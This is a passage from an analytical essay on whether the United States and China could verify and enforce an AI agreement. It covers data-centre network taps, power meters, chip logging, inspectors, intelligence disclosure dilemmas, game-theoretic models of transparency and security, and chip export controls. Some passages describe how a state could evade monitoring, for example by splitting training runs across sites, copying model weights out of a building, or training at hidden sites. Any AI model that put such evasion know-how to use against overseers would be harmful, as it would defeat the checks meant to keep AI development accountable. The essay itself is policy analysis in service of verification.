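2. The taps turn each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. The inspector receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
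4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed computing facility.
5. The facility re-runs the work and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

The operator does not know which records the inspector will choose, so it has to keep all of them accurate. The taps still need guards and cameras, and they provide no information about a data centre that has no taps.

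Most of the parts for a verification system are available. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Taps on its internal cables would add roughly 0.2–1.5% to the cost of the data centre, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Amodo, a hardware company, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Prototypes exist, but no complete system has withstood a government's attempts to fool it.

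**Mutually trusted data centres.** The sealed facility in step 5 is difficult to build because the inspected state worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspecting state worries that it has been rigged to give false answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a data centre that both states check, possibly on neutral ground. No such facility exists, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya would avoid the need for shared trust by repeating the same calculation on separate machines from different suppliers, so that differing answers would reveal a problem.

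**Chips that record their own use.** Security features inside a chip could record its work in more detail than any outside device. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues warn that a state may not trust the supplier and that owners might have to replace insecure chips. Alternatively, a separate security processor could sit in a tamper-resistant case beside each existing chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

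They also suggest a simpler precaution that reveals nothing about the work. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model's answers to users take up very little, so the groups could still serve users but would be of little use for a large training run. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment.

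### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Human inspectors could start before any of these devices is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs and code, question employees and visit the data centres. Most companies already record much of this information for their own use. The inspectors could check compliance with rules that a power meter cannot monitor, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised.

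The best reason to think verification need not wait for new technology is that governments could place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The drawback is that a rival's inspectors would see nearly everything. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets useful in an attack, so governments would face the most severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors at a known company also would not see a military project somewhere else.

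Employees might report a secret project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, and both have precedents. They work less well when few people know about the violation, or when those people are loyal or lie well. A government could restrict the project to a few trusted engineers and threaten their families. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, leaving fewer who could expose it.

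A winner without access cannot interview its rival's employees or install taps. It can recruit spies and welcome defectors, but the Oxford researchers think one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing without that state's cooperation. Satellites can reveal that a rival has built a large data centre, but the winner would need much the same access as a treaty inspector to know that the rival is not training a forbidden model inside it.

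### How long the missing tools would take

Published estimates of the time needed to develop verification vary, partly because they cover different systems. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. In July 2025, the Oxford group judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation, allows one to two years to develop verification technology that does not depend on trust, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

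Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They give no date for that progress.

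The estimates that assume serious effort count from the day that effort begins, and so far the effort has been small. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, and he described the field as tiny and short of both money and talent. Interest has grown since then. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

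If world-transforming AI is only a year or two away, the technical tools may arrive too late. For verification, at least, the premise that the capabilities exist before the race is decided would then depend on whether governments were willing to admit human inspectors.

### Why limits on computing power weaken

Developers can spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a large run split among sites with about 5,000 chips each, half the size that satellites can reliably find. Splitting the work has usually slowed training because the sites have to exchange so much data, but engineers keep reducing the delay. The Oxford group assumes the delay will become minimal, so it designs its proposals to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

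Better algorithms also let developers build the same model with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Inspectors would then be looking for a few shipping containers instead of a 10-megawatt data centre. A treaty could lower its computing limit every year to keep up, but it would then cover many more computers, including some that now do harmless work.

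Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict both large training runs and research on better algorithms. This would slow the decline, but a researcher with a new idea is even harder to detect than a small data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including some aimed at covert projects.

Nobody knows how long limits on computing power will remain enforceable. Plan A assumes it will take about ten years before developers could use computing power that nobody can track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the chip industry to remain concentrated in the coming years, so new chips should stay traceable for a while. If untracked computing power became available or the chip industry became less concentrated, a winner would also find it harder to keep its rival contained.

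### How much an alarm or a clean year tells you

Every inspection system misses some violations and raises some false alarms. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and that over a year their system detects 80% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the rival is complying.

In 1,000 such cases, the rival would cheat in 100, and the system would catch 80 of these and miss 20. In the 900 cases where the rival complies, the system would raise 45 false alarms and no alarm in the other 855. If a year passes without an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is therefore 20 in 875, or about 2%. If there is an alarm, the chance is 80 in 125, or 64%.

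A year without alarms is reassuring, but an alarm is hard to act on because more than a third of them would be false. A government that left the treaty after every alarm would soon end it, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation that reveals more and more until it can tell a technical fault from deliberate cheating.

Several weak methods can be strong in combination. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three independent layers each detect half of all violations, together they detect 87.5%. But if each layer has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm about an innocent state rises to about 14%. With the same 10% starting suspicion, an alarm from at least one layer would then mean only a 41% chance of cheating.

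If the officials waited until two layers raised an alarm, false alarms would fall to 0.7% and a double alarm would mean an 88% chance of cheating, but the system would catch only half of all violations. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm start an investigation and to require more evidence before accusing the other side.

These calculations depend on the layers being independent. Whistleblowing and interviews are not fully independent if the same security service intimidates the employees involved in both. A hidden site could also defeat the power meters, taps and chip logs together, because inspectors would have installed none of them there.

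The power meter's simulated results are better than those in the example. With a detection rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an alarm would raise a suspicion from 10% to 99%. Inspectors who monitored 1,000 honest data centres would still expect about one false alarm.

### Detecting a violation in time

The yearly detection rate can be misleading because a training run may take much less than a year. A system that has a 12.5% chance of catching a violation each month will catch about 80% of violations that continue for a year. If the violator needs only three months to train its model, the chance of catching it before training ends is 33%. If officials then need a month to investigate the alarm, the system has to detect the violation within the first two months, and the chance falls to 23%.

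Inspectors therefore have to look more often as training gets faster. An annual visit is nearly useless for a cluster that could pass the limit in three days. Continuous power readings would be much better, but only at sites the inspectors know about.

A state could let inspectors shut down the data centre where it trained a model and still keep a copy of the model on a drive in a safe. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which someone could send over a fast office connection in about ten minutes. The leading models are larger but no harder to copy. The state could run its copy on far fewer chips than it needed for training, and no inspector could prove that the last copy was gone. Enriched uranium is easier to account for because nobody can copy it and inspectors can weigh what they recover.

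Slow connections can delay the transfer of a model's weights out of a data center. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model out of a building at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive. These measures work only in monitored buildings, so they do not help with a secret site.

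A treaty can allow earlier detection by requiring approval before training starts. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. An unapproved run in that range would be a violation from its first day, so inspectors could object before knowing what the finished model could do.

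## Intelligence superiority: seeing a rival's progress without its consent

A state has intelligence superiority when it knows more about its rival's AI programme than the rival wishes to reveal, and more than the rival knows about the state's own programme. Treaty inspectors only need to find out whether a state is keeping to a limit, but a state trying to win also wants to know how far its rival has got, what it will try next and how soon it might succeed.

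Verification often depends on access that the inspected state has agreed to give. Spies and hackers can obtain what a rival is trying to hide without its permission, but they can lose their source once the rival discovers it. Intelligence superiority is also one-sided by definition, and a government that learns something secretly often can't show others how it knows.

### Evidence that a state cannot show

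Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this last problem a disclosure dilemma. A government that publishes evidence of a violation may get other states to condemn or punish the violator. But publication also shows the violator how it was caught, so it can change its habits. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. This alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. Carnegie and Carson write that in 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. The officials kept quiet even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act.

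Leaving out the sensitive details doesn't help much. Suppose an engineer tells an American agency where China has hidden a data centre. If the United States publishes the address, China can look for the leak among the few people who knew it. If the United States publishes only the accusation, other governments have to take its word, and they know it might have reasons to lie.

A treaty partner usually needs allies to join in sanctions, so intelligence it can't share with them is less useful to it than to a race winner strong enough to act alone. The shared-capabilities argument's assumption that intelligence is equally useful for winning and for agreeing therefore doesn't hold here.

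Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have procedures for handling confidential information. Sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies and the verification body, but Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers it critical to effective verification.

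Such a body would be harder to set up for AI. The tribunal's suspects had no part in running it, but China would expect its own officials to sit on any body that judged Chinese compliance. A well-informed government can also steer investigators towards its rivals by choosing which secrets to hand over.

A simpler method is to use the secret only to decide where to send inspectors. If they find the chips, the government can publish their findings without mentioning the engineer. The treaty would have to let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, and a rival that received several well-aimed requests would soon suspect that it had a spy.

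### Can anyone see how far a rival has got?

Much of the debate about whether states can observe AI progress concerns a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors. They suggested that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The threat works only if a state can tell when a rival is close to succeeding. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can tell this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

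Arnold's main objection is that intelligence agencies would be watching the wrong things. Chips and data centres are visible, but satellite images can't show a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn from less data, any of which could matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had spent considerably less than American companies spent on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

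He adds that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and put it to use before any agency understood what had happened. Agencies would also have many laboratories to watch. He counts at least a dozen in America working on frontier models, each somewhat decentralised, and several more in allied countries. Spying can itself raise tensions, because research plans stolen to gauge a laboratory's progress could also be used to catch up with it. A state that fears sabotage might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

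An agency can therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China is pulling ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new architecture until it is too late to respond.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how American agencies made both kinds of mistake about Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they failed to see how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. For years afterwards, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but in 2002 the agencies concluded that it was still pursuing banned weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, and the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq was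 good at hiding things. An agency that has missed a programme once will find it hard to be reassured even by a complete lack of evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards hasty or mistaken attacks in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopted the sabotage proposal. They also think a rival's progress is easier to see than Arnold allows, because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and most laboratories have such lax security that a well-resourced state can obtain their information. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, which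 would leave time to act.

The first part of this reply is right, but it doesn't solve the problem, because if poor visibility is a danger of every race, it is also a danger for a government that simply wants to win. The second part is better evidence that some progress is observable today, though it is less clear how long that will last. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that tightening security would take a long time and make a laboratory less competitive, but a government that came to see AI as a matter of survival might accept both.

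Arnold thinks China can track its rival's progress more easily than the United States can, because Western laboratories are poorly guarded, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that can watch its own people with few restrictions. American analysts can learn something from the many models Chinese companies publish, but much less about what those companies are still building.

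Someone who doubts that a country can gather this kind of intelligence must also doubt that the race can be won, if winning means containment, because the winner has to keep checking its rival. The doubt matters less if winning means finishing first or staying ahead, since a country can go as fast as it can with only a rough estimate of its lead. It would need a more precise estimate only if it wanted to slow down by no more than its lead, as Amodei suggests. A disarming strike requires the attacker to find weapons more than laboratories, though it would still want to know whether the rival was weeks away from the same ability.

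States are usually unwilling to let inspectors in. If they were willing, Arnold's critique would be a stronger objection to containment than to an agreement, because a treaty partner can negotiate for access that a winner would have to force.

### Why states refuse to be watched

Arms races are expensive, and both sides could keep the money if they agreed to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by opening its territory to inspectors. The transparency-security trade-off stops it from doing so: inspectors who can see whether it is arming can also see other things that would help an enemy.

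Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B might arm. In each period:

1. A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, or takes a costly action such as going to war or building up its own forces.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly try to arm, at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is immediately obvious, and B can then demand better terms.
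4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

Under a deal, A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if B is caught. B will comply if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *δ* is the weight the states put on the next period, *S* is the value they save by avoiding conflict, and *G* is how much better off B would be armed than punished. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, either because the cheating succeeds and everyone can see the result, or because it fails and A catches B. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

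If A's own intelligence meets this minimum, B doesn't have to open up or admit inspectors. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and relied on espionage to check compliance. In such cases the ability to spy on a rival directly supports an agreement, as Adler's argument supposes.

If A's own intelligence falls short, B has to open up, and a second condition applies. Access improves A's prospects in a conflict. If it improves them too much, A will do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. B can foresee this and will refuse. A deal survives only if

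1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W* is the value of conflict to A while B is open, *N* is its value to B once B is armed, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses before B arms. The left-hand side adds what A could get by seizing everything now and attacking next period to what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming. The security requirement is that this total not exceed what the whole dispute is worth, because otherwise no division can satisfy both states.

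Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Let *δ* be 0.95, so that the whole dispute is worth 20. Conflict would leave A with 9 and B with 7 and destroy the other 4. If B were armed, it could get 17 from conflict, but B loses 0.2 in each period it tries to arm.

| | Slow arming (*λ* = 10%) | Fast arming (*λ* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest detection rate that deters cheating, if monitoring reveals nothing else | 11% | 57% |
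| Most that access can add to A's value from conflict | 3.2 | 1.2 |

When B can arm three times as fast, A needs to catch a share of attempts about five times as large, and B can safely expose less than half as much. If AI speeds up AI research, the United States and China will move towards the right-hand column.

In this model, a deal is always possible when monitoring exposes nothing of military value, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, if B broke the deal, A would be no worse off than if there had never been one, and until then both would avoid the losses of conflict. So Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, that breakout would be easy, rules one out in the model only if the monitoring required would also expose too much.

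The model leaves out some real difficulties. Both states know every payoff, so neither can be overconfident about winning, and A never gets a false alarm. It also lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

Iraq is one of their main cases. By the late 1990s it had no banned weapons to hide, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials therefore lacked the evidence that might have reassured them.

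### Whether an AI project can be inspected safely

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have identified two properties of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more secrets an inspector is likely to see along the way.

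| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Missile silos: states can check from a distance, and little else is exposed | Warships: states can check from a distance and keep inspectors out |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: inspectors need access but see little else | Cyber weapons: inspectors need access and see too much |

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's inspectors can visit a power station and learn very little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the country uses it.

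One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI recognisable. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct chips or keep them on isolated networks. This could make it easier to limit particular weapons later. It would help less with detecting a secret superintelligence project, because the project need not be part of any weapon and its builders could leave out the watermark.

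Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail, but think a treaty covering only superintelligence would have a much better chance. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, so outsiders could distinguish it from most civilian work. Satellites could spot the construction of these data centres without revealing anything new about the country's other secrets. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no army or industry depends on it yet. They also think a state would accept some exposure because the danger it avoids is so great. Their main proposed precaution is to keep the clusters that train the largest models away from the computers that run AI for the armed forces.

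This is a good reply to the claim that AI as such can't be inspected, but "most civilian work" leaves out the companies that matter most. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most frontier AI companies plan to automate AI research fully, so a superintelligence project might look exactly like the next commercial model. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one data centre cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector trying to measure a training run there could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work. Civilian and national security work can also share models. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had deployed Claude in a Top Secret environment to help the US nuclear security agency evaluate risks.

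Suppose both governments follow Katzke and Futerman's advice and move all military work to separate buildings. Inspectors can then visit the commercial sites without seeing anything military. But they can't enter the military buildings, and a government that wanted to cheat would train its model there.

How serious this is depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, an exempt military site with 10,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in three days. If the limit were a thousand times higher, it would take about eight years. Outside measurements of power and cooling might then be enough to show that an exempt site was too small to matter, and Katzke and Futerman's separation would work. With a low limit, inspectors would have to go inside. Katzke and Futerman concede that distributed training and better algorithms would make control harder. Both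 would push a treaty towards lower limits, which would require inspections inside the sites that governments least want to open.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring technology can make agreements harder. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors watch it. Both countries could keep developing AI and would only have to give each other warning.

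Even this could set off a feedback loop:

1. The inspected state worries about what else the monitors could work out from its data, so it gives them less.
2. With less data, the monitors are less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home seize on the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, and the inspected state worries more.

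AI adds to the worry that monitoring data will reveal more than a state meant to share. A series of reports containing only totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and hiring, such data might reveal when a new model was due. Monitors can also keep the data, so a state that hands over a year of records has to consider what a much better AI system could extract from them later. It therefore judges each request for data by the worst case.

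Suppose, using the model's invented numbers, that a fast-arming state's data give the monitor a 70% detection rate and add 1 to the monitor's value from conflict. These values meet both requirements for a deal. Better software then raises detection to 80%, but the same data now add 2, which is more than the 1.2 the state can bear. If the state cuts back the data until they add only 1.2, and detection falls in proportion, the monitor catches only 48% of attempts. That is below even the 57% needed when monitoring reveals nothing else, so the deal is no longer possible.

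New software could instead leave more room for a deal if it improved detection more than it improved guesses about everything else. A state that gets better at watching from outside also needs less access. Daley's loop is most dangerous where outside observation is weakest, such as inside a data centre.

His first remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the treaty's question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore the rest are not enough: "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture". Cankaya's sealed facility, which would release only an agreed answer, has the same aim. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that this would work for a whole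 data centre against a determined state. No filter can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

He also wants experts to test objections to the treaty. If someone objected that a country could hide a training run by splitting it up, a panel would try it under rules agreed beforehand, have others repeat the test, and report how often the method worked and how certain the panel was. The details would stay secret so that the report didn't teach anyone how to cheat. This would make it harder to revive the same objection whenever a deal was close. It depends on both governments trusting the panel, and a lack of trust is already much of the problem between them.

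Finally, Daley wants the two countries to start joint technical tests before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. He proposes short cycles of testing that could start with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He expects all these measures to slow the loop but not break it, and they depend on both governments wanting warning. Daley sees no incentive for the leading country to take part if it thinks its advantage will be lasting and decisive.

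### Which state would sign?

Suppose two states, North and South, are in a race. Both know that North reads every message in South's laboratories while South can see nothing in North's.

If North and South negotiate a treaty without inspections, North can sign it safely, because it would catch South cheating at once. South should refuse, because it would have no way to check whether North was keeping its promise.

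If the treaty includes inspections, their positions reverse, and North is the one that would have to be persuaded. South would be eager to sign because it would get its first look at North and lose nothing by opening its own sites, where North has already seen everything. North would learn nothing new and would expose all that it has kept hidden.

Whether North could be persuaded depends partly on who is ahead. If North is ahead and expects its lead to be decisive, it will probably refuse, for the reason Daley gives. If North is behind, it knows this and has good reason to want South stopped. But inspections would then show South that it was winning, and South might lose interest in the treaty. South's ignorance might help the negotiations, because South has more to fear from the race if it doesn't know it is ahead.

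North also has to consider how South will behave if South still can't see North's progress. Arnold describes a state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence but can't find out. It can wait for better information or attack before it is too late, and it may decide that waiting is riskier. North might open some of its sites just to reassure South. Otherwise, North's spying could improve every year without bringing an agreement any closer.

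The United States and China each know more about their rival than South does and less than North does. If Arnold is right that China finds it easier to spy on American laboratories than the reverse, the United States is closer to South's position and would need inspections more than China would. China, however, is likely to find inspections more threatening. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a state least where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites, and most where the government hides a great deal from foreigners and its own people.

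## Enforcement capacity: making a rival stop

A state that catches a rival working on a forbidden project still needs enforcement capacity to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) divides this capacity into denial, which makes the project likely to fail, and punishment, which leaves the violator worse off even if the project succeeds.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, sets a modest standard for an AI pact. She used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. Since verification will never be perfect, she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and costly enough, that each state does better by complying. As an inequality, a state complies if

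*pC* > *G*

*G* is what a state would gain by cheating if nobody responded, *C* is what it would lose if others responded, and *p* is the chance that other states detect the cheating and respond in time. If a state would gain 4 by cheating and lose 10 from the response, *p* has to be more than 40% to deter it.

### Forms of enforcement

The table lists the main forms of enforcement from mildest to most severe.

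| Form | For a state trying to win | For a state upholding an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one's own restraint | No use if it is already going as fast as it can | The cheapest response, if it can still catch up |
| Sanctions | Weaken the rival, at some cost to itself | Raise the cost of cheating, especially if other countries join in |
| Denying chips | Preserves a lead | Slows a violator that has few chips in stock |
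| Sabotage | Buys time to finish first | Buys time for diplomacy |
| Military strikes | Could destroy known sites, but might start a war | A last resort, more credible against a small state than a nuclear power |

The mildest form of enforcement is the threat to resume the work given up under a treaty, and it is the only form that is useless to a state in an all-out race. A treaty partner can always make this threat without anyone's permission. But if the violator has a secret six-month head start, the injured state begins six months behind, and recursive self-improvement could widen the gap. A state could strengthen its threat by keeping its data centres and engineers ready to restart, but its rival would then worry that it was preparing a breakout of its own.

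Sanctions hurt both sides when the economies are as large and connected as those of the United States and China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption has already changed American chip policy and given Beijing leverage. Bessent says the United States wants only to "de-risk", not to decouple economically from China, according to AsiaOne.

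China's ability to retaliate is purely an obstacle for an American government that wants to win, but it partly helps a treaty, because China also needs some way to punish the United States for cheating.

### What the United States restricts

Chip controls are the main tool the United States already uses against Chinese AI development. It introduced them in 2022 and has changed them several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. After meeting Xi late in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed applications case by case.

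The H200 is still the best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

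Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

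The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and has three main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
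- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.
- Factories that make chips for designers without American approval have fewer ways to show that the chips fall outside the controls.

The American rule's computing threshold for data centres equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. That is small for a company serving millions of users, but in a little over five weeks it could reach the limit on a training run in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The rule is meant to keep China behind, and a treaty with a low limit would need much tighter control.

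Chip controls also depend on a government's willingness to apply them to its own companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The department put it on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the reports came out.

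### How far China depends on foreign chips

The Chinese government is trying to reduce the country's dependence on American chips, even though its companies need more computing power. China admitted its first H200s in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

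Beijing is already turning away most H200s, which weakens any American threat to withhold them. It could also let in the chips that are in Hong Kong if the United States cut off further supplies. The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that the biggest models used tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. It argued that the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which ones it can buy.

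But the companies' use of foreign data centres suggests that they still lack enough computing power at home. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". One reason is the machinery needed to make them. China relies on just 343 deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, for advanced chipmaking, according to Chiu in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*. A Chinese-built alternative may reach chipmakers later this year, but Chiu says it is not yet ready for production. He adds that American and allied companies speed China's progress by continuing to service its equipment, so Washington could withhold that servicing too.

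Rhodium Group has estimated, for two scenarios, how much computing power the United States would have compared with Chinese companies, including what those companies rent abroad. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States stops most renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
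|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy makes a large difference if Chinese factories struggle and a much smaller one if they succeed. Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

Opponents of strict chip controls think the controls help Chinese factories succeed. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. It also points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable models despite the controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States keeps a fixed advantage by selling China a limited number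 of chips, with their quality pegged to that of China's own.

If China keeps buying American chips, the threat to cut them off stays useful for longer, but China will also have more chips if the United States ever carries it out. Because of those extra chips, a state that wants a lead can reasonably prefer strict controls, but a state that wants to bargain needs China to have something to lose.

Even in the strictest scenario, chip controls would not make China stop. China would still have a twelfth or a seventeenth of America's computing power, which is ample for a secret project that only has to exceed a low treaty limit. Chips already in China would also keep working. Chip controls are therefore enough to maintain a lasting lead, but not to contain China unless the forbidden system needs more computing power than China can assemble.

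### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

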